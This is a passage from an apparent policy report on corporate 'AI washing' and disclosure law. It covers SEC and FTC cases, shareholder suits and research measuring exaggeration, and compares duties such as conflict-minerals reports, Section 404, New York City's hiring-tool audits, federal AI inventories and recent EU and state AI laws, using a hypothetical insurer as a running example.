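The FTC can also demand information from companies it has not accused of anything. In November 2023 it made it easier for its staff to issue such demands in AI investigations, according to Latham & Watkins. In September 2025 it required seven chatbot developers to explain how they test and monitor their products. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A company that receives such a demand has to gather its test results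 and incident records even if it never boasted about them. Most of the companies involved are AI developers, though, and probably have these records already, while an insurer with an untested hiring screen is much less likely to receive a demand.

### Companies that knew and companies that had not checked

| Case | Did the company know the truth? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Yes, and it had told the SEC's examiners | $225,000 penalty |
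| Global Predictions | Unclear, since it had no records | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto, its own software | Yes | Order to obey the law, no penalty |
| Presto, Hi Auto's software | No | Covered by the same order |
| Nate's founder | Yes, according to the SEC and prosecutors | Civil suit and criminal charges |
| DoNotPay | No, according to the FTC | $193,000 payment |
| IntelliVision | No evidence for its claims, according to the FTC | Order restricting its claims, no payment |
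| Workado | No reliable evidence, according to the FTC | Order restricting its claims, no payment |

In most of the SEC's cases, the company or its founder knew the truth. Those cases punish dishonest or confused claims, and a company could avoid them by publishing what it already knows. Companies that have not checked their systems face penalties mainly where the law requires evidence for a claim, as it does under the FTC's standard and the Marketing Rule.

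These cases may exaggerate how often companies know their AI claims are false. A case is much easier to prove when an executive has admitted in a message that the AI does none of the work, and a company that has never tested its system has no such message for investigators to find. There could be many more companies like DoNotPay than companies like Nate.

The steps the companies took afterward mostly concerned their wording. Global Predictions removed advertisements, hired a consultant to review its marketing and trained its employees. Delphia had a compliance manager and consultants to review what it published, and Presto rewrote its filings. These are sensible steps for a company that said something untrue, but none required anyone to test an AI system.

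The law firm Mayer Brown told investment advisers that their legal and compliance staff need a real understanding of the technology and how their company uses it to review its marketing properly. An adviser that followed this advice would learn something about its AI, but it is unknown how many did.

### How likely a case is

Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counts 23 AI-related actions that the SEC has brought in federal court since 2000. Most concerned promotional schemes or public share offerings that never took place. Only three involved public companies, all of them small. The count leaves out settlements reached in the SEC's own administrative proceedings, such as Presto's. By 2024, 444 of the S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their annual reports, so a large company could reasonably think the SEC was very unlikely to bring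 a case over such a statement.

Shareholders sue more often, filing 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of them alleging exaggeration, according to figures from the consulting firm Secretariat in Fortune (2026). Another consulting firm, Keystone, counts about 16 in 2025, or roughly 8 percent of all federal securities class actions that year. Fortune reports that many newer disputes are no longer about whether the AI exists. Keystone describes allegations that companies overstated what their AI can do or how much money it brings in. A company can easily show that it has a claims model, but it needs measurements to show that the model saves $60 million a year.

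Sixteen suits a year is still a small number. By the counts of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, roughly 2,600 companies named AI as a risk in 2024. If all 16 suits were against these companies, the average company's chance of facing one was about 0.6 percent. Companies that exaggerate must run a higher risk. If one in ten exaggerated and all the suits were against them, their chance would be about 6 percent.

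Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. According to EconoTimes, Reuters did not name any companies or filings, but it mentioned investors' worries about an AI bubble and about circular deals, in which AI companies finance one another's purchases. Those worries are more about money than about whether AI systems work as described.

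### Companies that overstate and companies that understate

In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju (2025) tries to measure exaggeration without relying on lawsuits. Each year, Ju sorts companies into ten bands relative to their peers, once by how much they discuss their past AI investment in annual reports or earnings calls, and once by the share of their employees with AI skills, taken from LinkedIn data. A company in the ninth band for talk and the third for staff scores 6, which counts as AI washing. With the bands reversed, it scores −6, which Ju calls "AI hushing".

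Companies' talk about AI was almost unrelated to their staffing. Lawsuits over AI washing were concentrated among companies with high exaggeration scores, which suggests that shareholders sue roughly the right companies and that the score has some validity. Companies also exaggerated more when their competitors spent heavily on research, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in this competitive pressure raised the score by 0.78, about 15 percent of the score's standard deviation. The effect was stronger at companies whose disclosures contained more boilerplate, so vague text may sometimes accompany exaggeration, although lawyers defend it as caution.

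Staffing is an imperfect measure of AI use. Fenmoor's chatbot runs on another company's model and needs few specialists, so Fenmoor could describe it accurately and still appear to exaggerate. Ju's method may mistake companies that buy AI for companies that exaggerate, and many companies outside the technology industry buy AI.

The research summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) is more favorable to companies, finding that those with more AI-skilled staff are more likely to disclose AI in their annual reports. The two results can both be true, because having specialists may make a company more likely to mention AI, while the amount it then writes may depend on what its competitors are doing.

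Neither study compares companies before and after the SEC's first cases in March 2024, so neither can show whether penalties changed what companies say. Ju's scores could be used to make that comparison. If enforcement works, high scores should have fallen after the cases. But scores could fall because companies talked less about AI or because they hired more AI staff, and only the hiring might suggest that companies were learning more about their systems.

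Ju also notes that the SEC gives little attention to hushing. A company that has many AI specialists but says little about them probably understands its systems well and wants to hide them from competitors. Penalties for exaggeration give it another reason to keep quiet.

### Checking, guessing or saying nothing

Fenmoor, the firm in the earlier example, is deciding whether to publish its claim that its model estimates repair costs to within 5 percent. All the figures are invented. Fenmoor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the claim is false, and a false claim that leads to a case would cost it $20 million. A proper test would cost $250,000. Fenmoor can say nothing, publish the claim untested, or test it and publish only if it is true.

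| | Say nothing | Publish untested | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim worth $300,000 to Fenmoor, 5% chance that a false claim leads to a case | $0 | −$100,000 | −$70,000 |
| Claim worth $1 million, 5% chance | $0 | $600,000 | $350,000 |
| Claim worth $1 million, 10% chance | $0 | $200,000 | $350,000 |

In the first row, publishing the claim untested brings in $300,000 but has an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.05 × $20 million, or $400,000. Testing costs $250,000 and leaves a 60 percent chance of earning $300,000, so Fenmoor does best by making no claim. In the second row, the claim is valuable enough that Fenmoor does best by publishing it untested. Testing is the best choice only in the third row. With a $1 million claim, that requires a chance of more than about 8 percent that a false statement leads to a case. The rough estimate of 6 percent from the count of shareholder suits is below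 that, though a real company's figures could easily differ.

The example leaves out what Fenmoor would gain from a test besides the right to boast. Comparing estimates with bills would have exposed the hail problem before it cost $38 million. But a company that sees this benefit has a reason to test even without the threat of penalties.

*The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation* (2026) includes a computer simulation of stronger enforcement. Regulators inspect the simulated companies every ten periods and impose a fine of half that period's profits on any they catch AI washing. The share of companies engaged in AI washing falls from 45 to 28 percent, and some of the rest find more covert methods. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and involve no real companies. The assumed fines are also far larger than real ones. Half of Fenmoor's annual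 profit would be $150 million, while the SEC fined Delphia $225,000.

The mildest form of pressure is an SEC comment letter asking a company to support a claim about its AI. The company may satisfy the staff by either sending evidence or deleting the claim. Researchers could use the published correspondence to count how many companies respond with test results and how many only rewrite the sentence. That would be an easy way to learn whether asking for evidence leads companies to gather it.

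Companies have strong reasons to keep promoting their AI, and most of the filings that Strauss and colleagues classified were positive in tone. Some companies may therefore respond to penalties by making vaguer claims instead of going silent. Their lawyers can keep the praise but remove the details that anyone could check. Fenmoor, for example, could replace "Our claims model estimates repair costs to within 5 percent" with "We use advanced AI to make our claims process faster and more accurate." Courts often treat such general praise as too vague for investors to rely on, so the new sentence is legally safer, and Fenmoor can write it without testing anything.

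Companies that say little about their AI are rarely penalized for exaggeration. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that Woodcock's staff are also looking for fraud by companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. That could include concealment as well as exaggeration, but a company seldom commits fraud just by saying nothing.

A Justice Department policy rewards checking more directly. In March 2024 the department's leaders announced that prosecutors would consider how well a company manages AI risks when they assess its compliance program, according to Latham & Watkins. Fenmoor could get credit for testing its hiring screen even if it had never mentioned the screen in public, but only if prosecutors were already investigating the company.

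## Whether duties to inventory, audit or report incidents work better

Fenmoor can avoid a penalty for exaggeration by saying nothing about its AI, and no securities rule makes it test the hiring screen. Other laws do make organizations find out which country a metal came from, whether their accounts are reliable, or how a hiring tool treats women. Supporters of disclosure duties should expect laws like these to improve companies' understanding of their AI systems more directly. Skeptics can reply that a company may commission an audit as carelessly as it writes a risk factor. Atkins and Peirce, who object to steering companies through securities law, could accept such duties in other laws.

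Four such duties have been in force long enough to judge. Two of them, the rules on conflict minerals and financial controls, apply to companies that file 10-Ks. The other two, New York City's law on hiring tools and the federal government's AI inventories, concern AI itself, but the inventories cover only public bodies. The evidence on the inventories comes from government auditors who interviewed officials and read internal lists. The evidence on the minerals and hiring rules comes mostly from what companies published.

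### Tracing metals to their source

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo have used to finance themselves. A listed company whose products need these metals must ask whether they came from Congo or one of its nine neighbors. If they may have, it must investigate its suppliers and file a report with the SEC. Companies may still buy the metals, but Congress hoped that customers and investors would press them to buy elsewhere. Maciá (2023) points out that few researchers had tested whether such laws put any pressure on companies.

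Companies had more than three years to prepare. *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) analyzed every report that more than 1,300 companies submitted. About 80 percent admitted that they could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only 1 percent could certify their products as conflict-free with near certainty. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*, 77 percent could not name the source in 2014, the first year of reporting, and 79 percent could not in 2015.

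Most companies blamed the size and complexity of their supply chains, and many added that their own suppliers had no duty to certify anything. Companies with more suppliers were less likely to vouch for their products, and spending more on the investigation did not significantly improve a company's chances of doing so. Kim and Davis conclude that companies could not see what happened three or more steps away in their supply chains, and were not hiding what they knew.

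*Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (Sarfaty, 2015) suggests that some of the ignorance may reflect a lack of effort, since only about 7 percent of companies reported strong investigative measures in 2014. The SEC has not pushed companies to investigate. In April 2017, its staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the investigation and filed only the short initial disclosure. Many companies may also have decided that the rule did not cover them, since about 1,280 filed in 2015 and the SEC had expected about 6,000.

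Most companies still did not understand their supply chains under the conflict minerals rule, but they had to say so. Item 105 does not require companies to admit that they don't understand their AI systems. A company may also claim more in its advertising than in a report the law requires. Intel advertised its commitment to conflict-free minerals, then reported to the SEC in 2016 that it could not certify its whole product line as conflict-free.

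An AI inventory should be easier to complete than a list of mines. Fenmoor built the claims model itself and has a contract with the vendor of the hiring screen, so it can ask its engineers and the vendor directly. The chatbot is the closest parallel to a distant mine, because if the law required Fenmoor to report what data went into the language model behind it, Fenmoor would probably have to answer that it could not find out.

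### Financial controls and the outside auditor

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess each year whether their company's controls over financial reporting work, and to publish the conclusion in the 10-K. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine the controls and publish a separate opinion.

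A control may be as simple as a rule that one employee enters a payment and another approves it. To test it, a company might pull 25 payments from the year and look for both names on each. If the control has failed badly enough that a material error could get into the accounts, managers must report a material weakness and cannot call the controls effective.

The auditor's check appears to matter. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that smaller companies exempt from it saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but lost $719 million in future earnings because some of them had weaknesses that they neither disclosed nor fixed. The second figure is much less certain because the researchers had to estimate how common undisclosed weaknesses were. Still, the estimated loss fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that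 companies invested more efficiently after they disclosed control weaknesses.

Section 404 already covers some AI. If Fenmoor uses the claims model to estimate what it will owe on unpaid claims, that estimate goes into the accounts. Fenmoor's managers and auditor would then have to test the controls around the model, and they would have a good chance of noticing the hail problem. If the model only makes payment offers, they would check that Fenmoor paid the right people and recorded the amounts correctly, but they would not have to ask why customers kept reopening claims. Section 404 would not cover the hiring screen in either case.

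Auditors of financial controls could also rely on established accounting standards and a large, licensed profession. AI auditors would have neither at first. New York City was the first place to require AI audits by law.

### Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit and the employer gives the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary on its website.

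The audit consists mainly of comparing selection rates. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply to Fenmoor, and the screen advances 150 of the men and 100 of the women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 25 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a company can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so Fenmoor could complete the audit every year without learning that its screen ranks older applicants lower.

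For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the audits in late 2023 by searching the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit. If Fenmoor's recruiters give the screen's ranking the same weight as an interview, Fenmoor can decide that the law does not apply without having to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues coined the term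 "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

They also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed what that company did without making it examine the software.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 percent of those companies reportedly use software to manage job applications, much of which uses some automation. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although audits are required every year.

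In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 300 more people had applied to Fenmoor without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the screen rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 100 out of 700 and their impact ratio to 0.48. If the screen advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.9. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 0.83 could be far from the truth. Gerchick and colleagues applied this test and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if the missing applicants resembled the others.

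Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law permits test data when an employer has too few records, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit of random scores does not measure how the tool treats people. The law also lets employers pool their data, so readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it.

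The auditors give a somewhat more favorable account. Some told researchers that clients first denied a bad result, then blamed the data, and eventually accepted it. One said the audit led clients to put together a single document about their system, and others used it to start broader work on AI policy. These auditors sell such services and worked only with companies that had agreed to an audit, but their accounts are among the few direct reports that a legal duty led a company to learn about its own AI. They also said that vendors resisted handing over data, and that one client that had never recorded applicants' sex assumed half of them were women.

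The city did little to enforce the law. It relied on complaints, and when state auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the right department. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

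DLA Piper now advises employers to inventory all the software they use in hiring and not to assume that a vendor's audit is good enough. If employers follow this advice, the prospect of stricter enforcement will have led them to meet the first of the four conditions for understanding, at least for hiring. Companies could have taken the same step in 2023, but few seem to have felt the need.

### The federal government's lists of its own AI

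US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI every year. President Trump imposed this duty by executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later. It is the closest test of whether a legal requirement to list AI systems produces a good list.

The early AI inventories were poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 large civilian agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Only five had provided complete information on every entry, and two had listed uses they later decided were not AI.

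The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, provides the best evidence that the duty still taught an organization something. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS drew up a list in August 2022 to comply with the public reporting rule, then created an internal inventory to track AI across the agency. The first list had 10 entries. By June 2025 the inventory had 126, including 65 that were exempt from publication. Two-thirds of the 126 had started since June 2022, which suggests that much of the growth came from new AI work.

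In 2023 or later, the IRS added 43 AI uses to its inventory that had begun before the first list came out. If all 10 original entries were sound, that list covered about a fifth of the AI work then under way, though changes in the reporting rules explain part of the gap. One tool, which looks for insider threats among users of IRS systems, took more than two and a half years to reach the inventory. In 2025, GAO still found omissions, including several AI tools that officials said contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency.

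An honest first attempt probably looks like a list that starts with 10 entries and grows as people find more. Fenmoor's questionnaire to its 14 department heads would probably miss things too. The IRS kept improving its list because it had to do the inventory every year, and GAO found some of the remaining gaps because its staff could read documents and question officials. Fenmoor has no outsider who could do that.

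Government-wide totals are weaker evidence of understanding, because a change in what agencies report can look like growth in AI use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69 percent more than a year earlier. But NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began reporting research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

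Agencies must also mark a use in the inventory as high-impact if AI is the principal basis for an important decision, and then report on testing, monitoring and appeals. By Brookings' count, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of this information. The agencies' published answers about risk are weaker than their lists of AI uses. Some agencies may have done a test but left the field blank. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, published less detail in 2025 than the year before.

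Agencies can also avoid the extra questions by reclassifying a system. Between 2024 and 2025 they downgraded 32 uses, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, they argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Employers in New York can make almost the same argument about a hiring tool. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. They had until April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses up to minimum standards or end them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, sometimes adding detail and sometimes removing the high-impact label.

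The Small Business Administration published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It had used machine learning against fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. When GAO asked, the agency produced an internal list of 21 uses from 2024, FedScoop reports, so it knew more about its AI than the public record suggested. Officials said that by March 2025 the agency had retired, paused or never deployed all 21 uses.

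Every large company would also have trouble listing all its uses of AI, because employees now encounter it in ordinary office software. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, calls it impracticable to list every instance, so agencies report common commercial products together and certify each year that they use them. A similar rule would keep Fenmoor's list short, but it would not reveal the unapproved tools.

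New York City, which requires audits of private employers' hiring tools, has had trouble listing its own AI tools. The state comptroller criticized the city's approach in 2023, and a follow-up found that the city still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). City agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools.

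Public bodies are an imperfect guide to companies. They have no share price to protect and face fewer lawsuits from investors, so they have less reason to leave failures out of their inventories. They also have less money for the work and, in 2025, lost many of the staff who did it. The inventories show that a duty to list AI systems can prompt organizations to look for them, even if they do it badly.

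### What current AI laws require

Most AI laws that require testing or reporting apply either to high-risk uses of AI or to the developers of the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act covers both, but in 2026 the EU postponed the duties that matter most to ordinary companies. The duties for systems such as hiring tools now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

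From then on, the seller of a hiring tool in the EU must manage its risks, test it, document how it works and itself assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. The seller must also collect data on the tool's performance after the sale and report serious incidents to a national regulator, normally within 15 days. Breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so a discriminatory hiring screen could qualify. The employer must monitor the tool and tell the seller and the regulator about serious incidents it identifies. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

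The duty to collect data after the sale is important for a system whose failures nobody notices. Form 8-K's cybersecurity item, by contrast, applies only after a company discovers an incident. An insurer with no business in Europe, such as Fenmoor, would benefit from the data-collection duty only if its vendor also sold the screen there and shared the results.

Developers of general-purpose models face separate rules. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident reporting duties specific to this kind of AI. Since then, two more US states have joined them:

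- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
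- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028.

None of the three laws applies to Fenmoor, even though its chatbot runs on another company's language model. They target catastrophic harm, so thousands of wrong answers about flood coverage would not be a critical safety incident. The developers they cover mostly test their models already, so the laws are likely to do more to share existing knowledge with outsiders than to create new knowledge.

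The public cannot yet judge how well companies comply. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may keep them confidential, and its first anonymized summary is due in 2027. New York and Illinois have not started, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Developers have published frameworks, but these describe only what the companies intend to do.

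### How the duties compare

| Duty | What the organization must find out | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict minerals reports | Where four metals came from | SEC staff, with an outside audit in limited cases | The company may report that it could not find out, and the SEC has rarely pressed |
| Section 404 | Whether financial controls work | Managers, plus an outside auditor at larger companies | The company must publish the weakness and may face SEC action |
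| Local Law 144 | How a hiring tool's results differ by sex and race | An auditor the employer hires, and the city, mostly after complaints | Fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though researchers knew of none by mid-2025 |
| Federal AI inventories | Which AI an agency uses, and the safeguards on high-impact uses | OMB and GAO | Public criticism, and from April 2026 an order to stop high-impact uses that miss the standards |
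| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | A system's risks, test results and serious incidents | Often the seller itself, and national regulators | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of revenue |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Severe risks of frontier models and critical incidents | State officials, plus an independent auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Fines, which in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation |

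Section 404 has the strongest combination of features. A company cannot opt out by reinterpreting what it does, and at larger companies an auditor with access to the records tests the company's assessment. New York's hiring law also uses auditors, but lets employers decide whether they need one. GAO is a capable outside checker of federal agencies, but it can only recommend changes. The four cases differ in too many ways to prove which feature matters most, but in every case with evidence, people learned more when an outsider could ask to see the records.

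### Learning from incidents without punishing the reporter

One problem with a duty to report incidents is that the people who know about a failure may suffer for reporting it. In their SEC filings, companies named only a handful of the AI failures that the press had reported, and Jaworski and Sutton found almost none in British annual reports. A separate channel that sends reports to someone other than investors might collect more.

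Wei and Heim looked at how nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, run incident reporting systems. Some systems aim to learn from mistakes and others to hold somebody responsible. Few do both well, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. Aviation separates the two aims. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, while NASA, which cannot punish them, runs a voluntary, confidential reporting system and can offer reporters some legal protection. Reports of near misses are also useful because they show a danger before anyone gets hurt.

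A customer might tell a call center worker at Fenmoor that the chatbot had promised flood coverage. Under SEC rules, that report would have to go through a manager and a lawyer and be judged material before anyone outside the company learned of it. A confidential channel would let the worker report it directly, and an analyst who received similar reports from ten insurers might spot a fault in the language model they share. The harm is too small for the state laws on frontier developers to cover this incident, or for a mandatory rule that applied only above a severity threshold.

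A channel like this suits chatbots and claims models, whose failures reach customers, but the hiring screen would still need an audit.

### Cost, paper compliance and the choice of scope

Companies spend more when they must investigate their AI systems than when they only have to describe them. Companies subject to the auditor's check under Section 404 spent an average of about $2.3 million a year on compliance, according to a survey that SEC staff published in 2009. That is manageable for Fenmoor, which has profits of $300 million, but a heavy expense for a company that earns $5 million. A bias audit of one hiring tool should cost far less than a review of every financial control. A law could also limit the expense by exempting small companies or by requiring full tests only of AI that makes decisions about people.

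The larger cost of an audit may come from what it reveals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bias audit costs Fenmoor $40,000 and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a disparity that leads to $1 million in legal costs. The expected cost is $40,000 + 0.2 × $1 million, or $240,000. A full year of fines at New York's top rate would be $1,500 × 365, or $547,500. Fenmoor would expect to save money by skipping the audit unless its chance of paying those fines exceeded about 44 percent. Wright and colleagues warn more generally that employers have a strong incentive toward "deliberate ignorance". Legislators could strengthen the incentive to audit with more inspections, or with some legal protection for a company that finds a problem and fixes it.

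The objection about paper compliance is also partly right, since some audits were based on random numbers and some inventories had blank fields. But these defects were visible because the law specified what the documents had to contain. A vague risk factor can't be checked for missing information in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send audits to a regulator, which would publish them in one place, and that each audit identify the version of the tool and the dates of the data. These details would make worthless audits easier to catch, though someone would still have to read them.

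The hardest objection to answer is that companies can declare themselves out of scope. Under a narrow definition of AI, a company can take its hiring screen out of scope by changing a sentence in its recruiting manual. A broad definition would cover spreadsheets and make companies waste effort, as the federal government found when it asked agencies in 2023 to list every regression model, however simple. It dropped the requirement a year later.

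Legislators can keep a narrow definition and still require companies to record each decision to leave a system out. The federal inventory records the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then excluded, so journalists and researchers could count them and question the reasons. The EU's Act requires a seller that decides a system of a listed type is not high-risk to document why. New York City has no such requirement, and 23 employers said that its law did not apply to them only after researchers emailed them. If Fenmoor had to file a one-page explanation for leaving out its hiring screen, somebody would have to find out how much weight its recruiters give the ranking and sign the answer.
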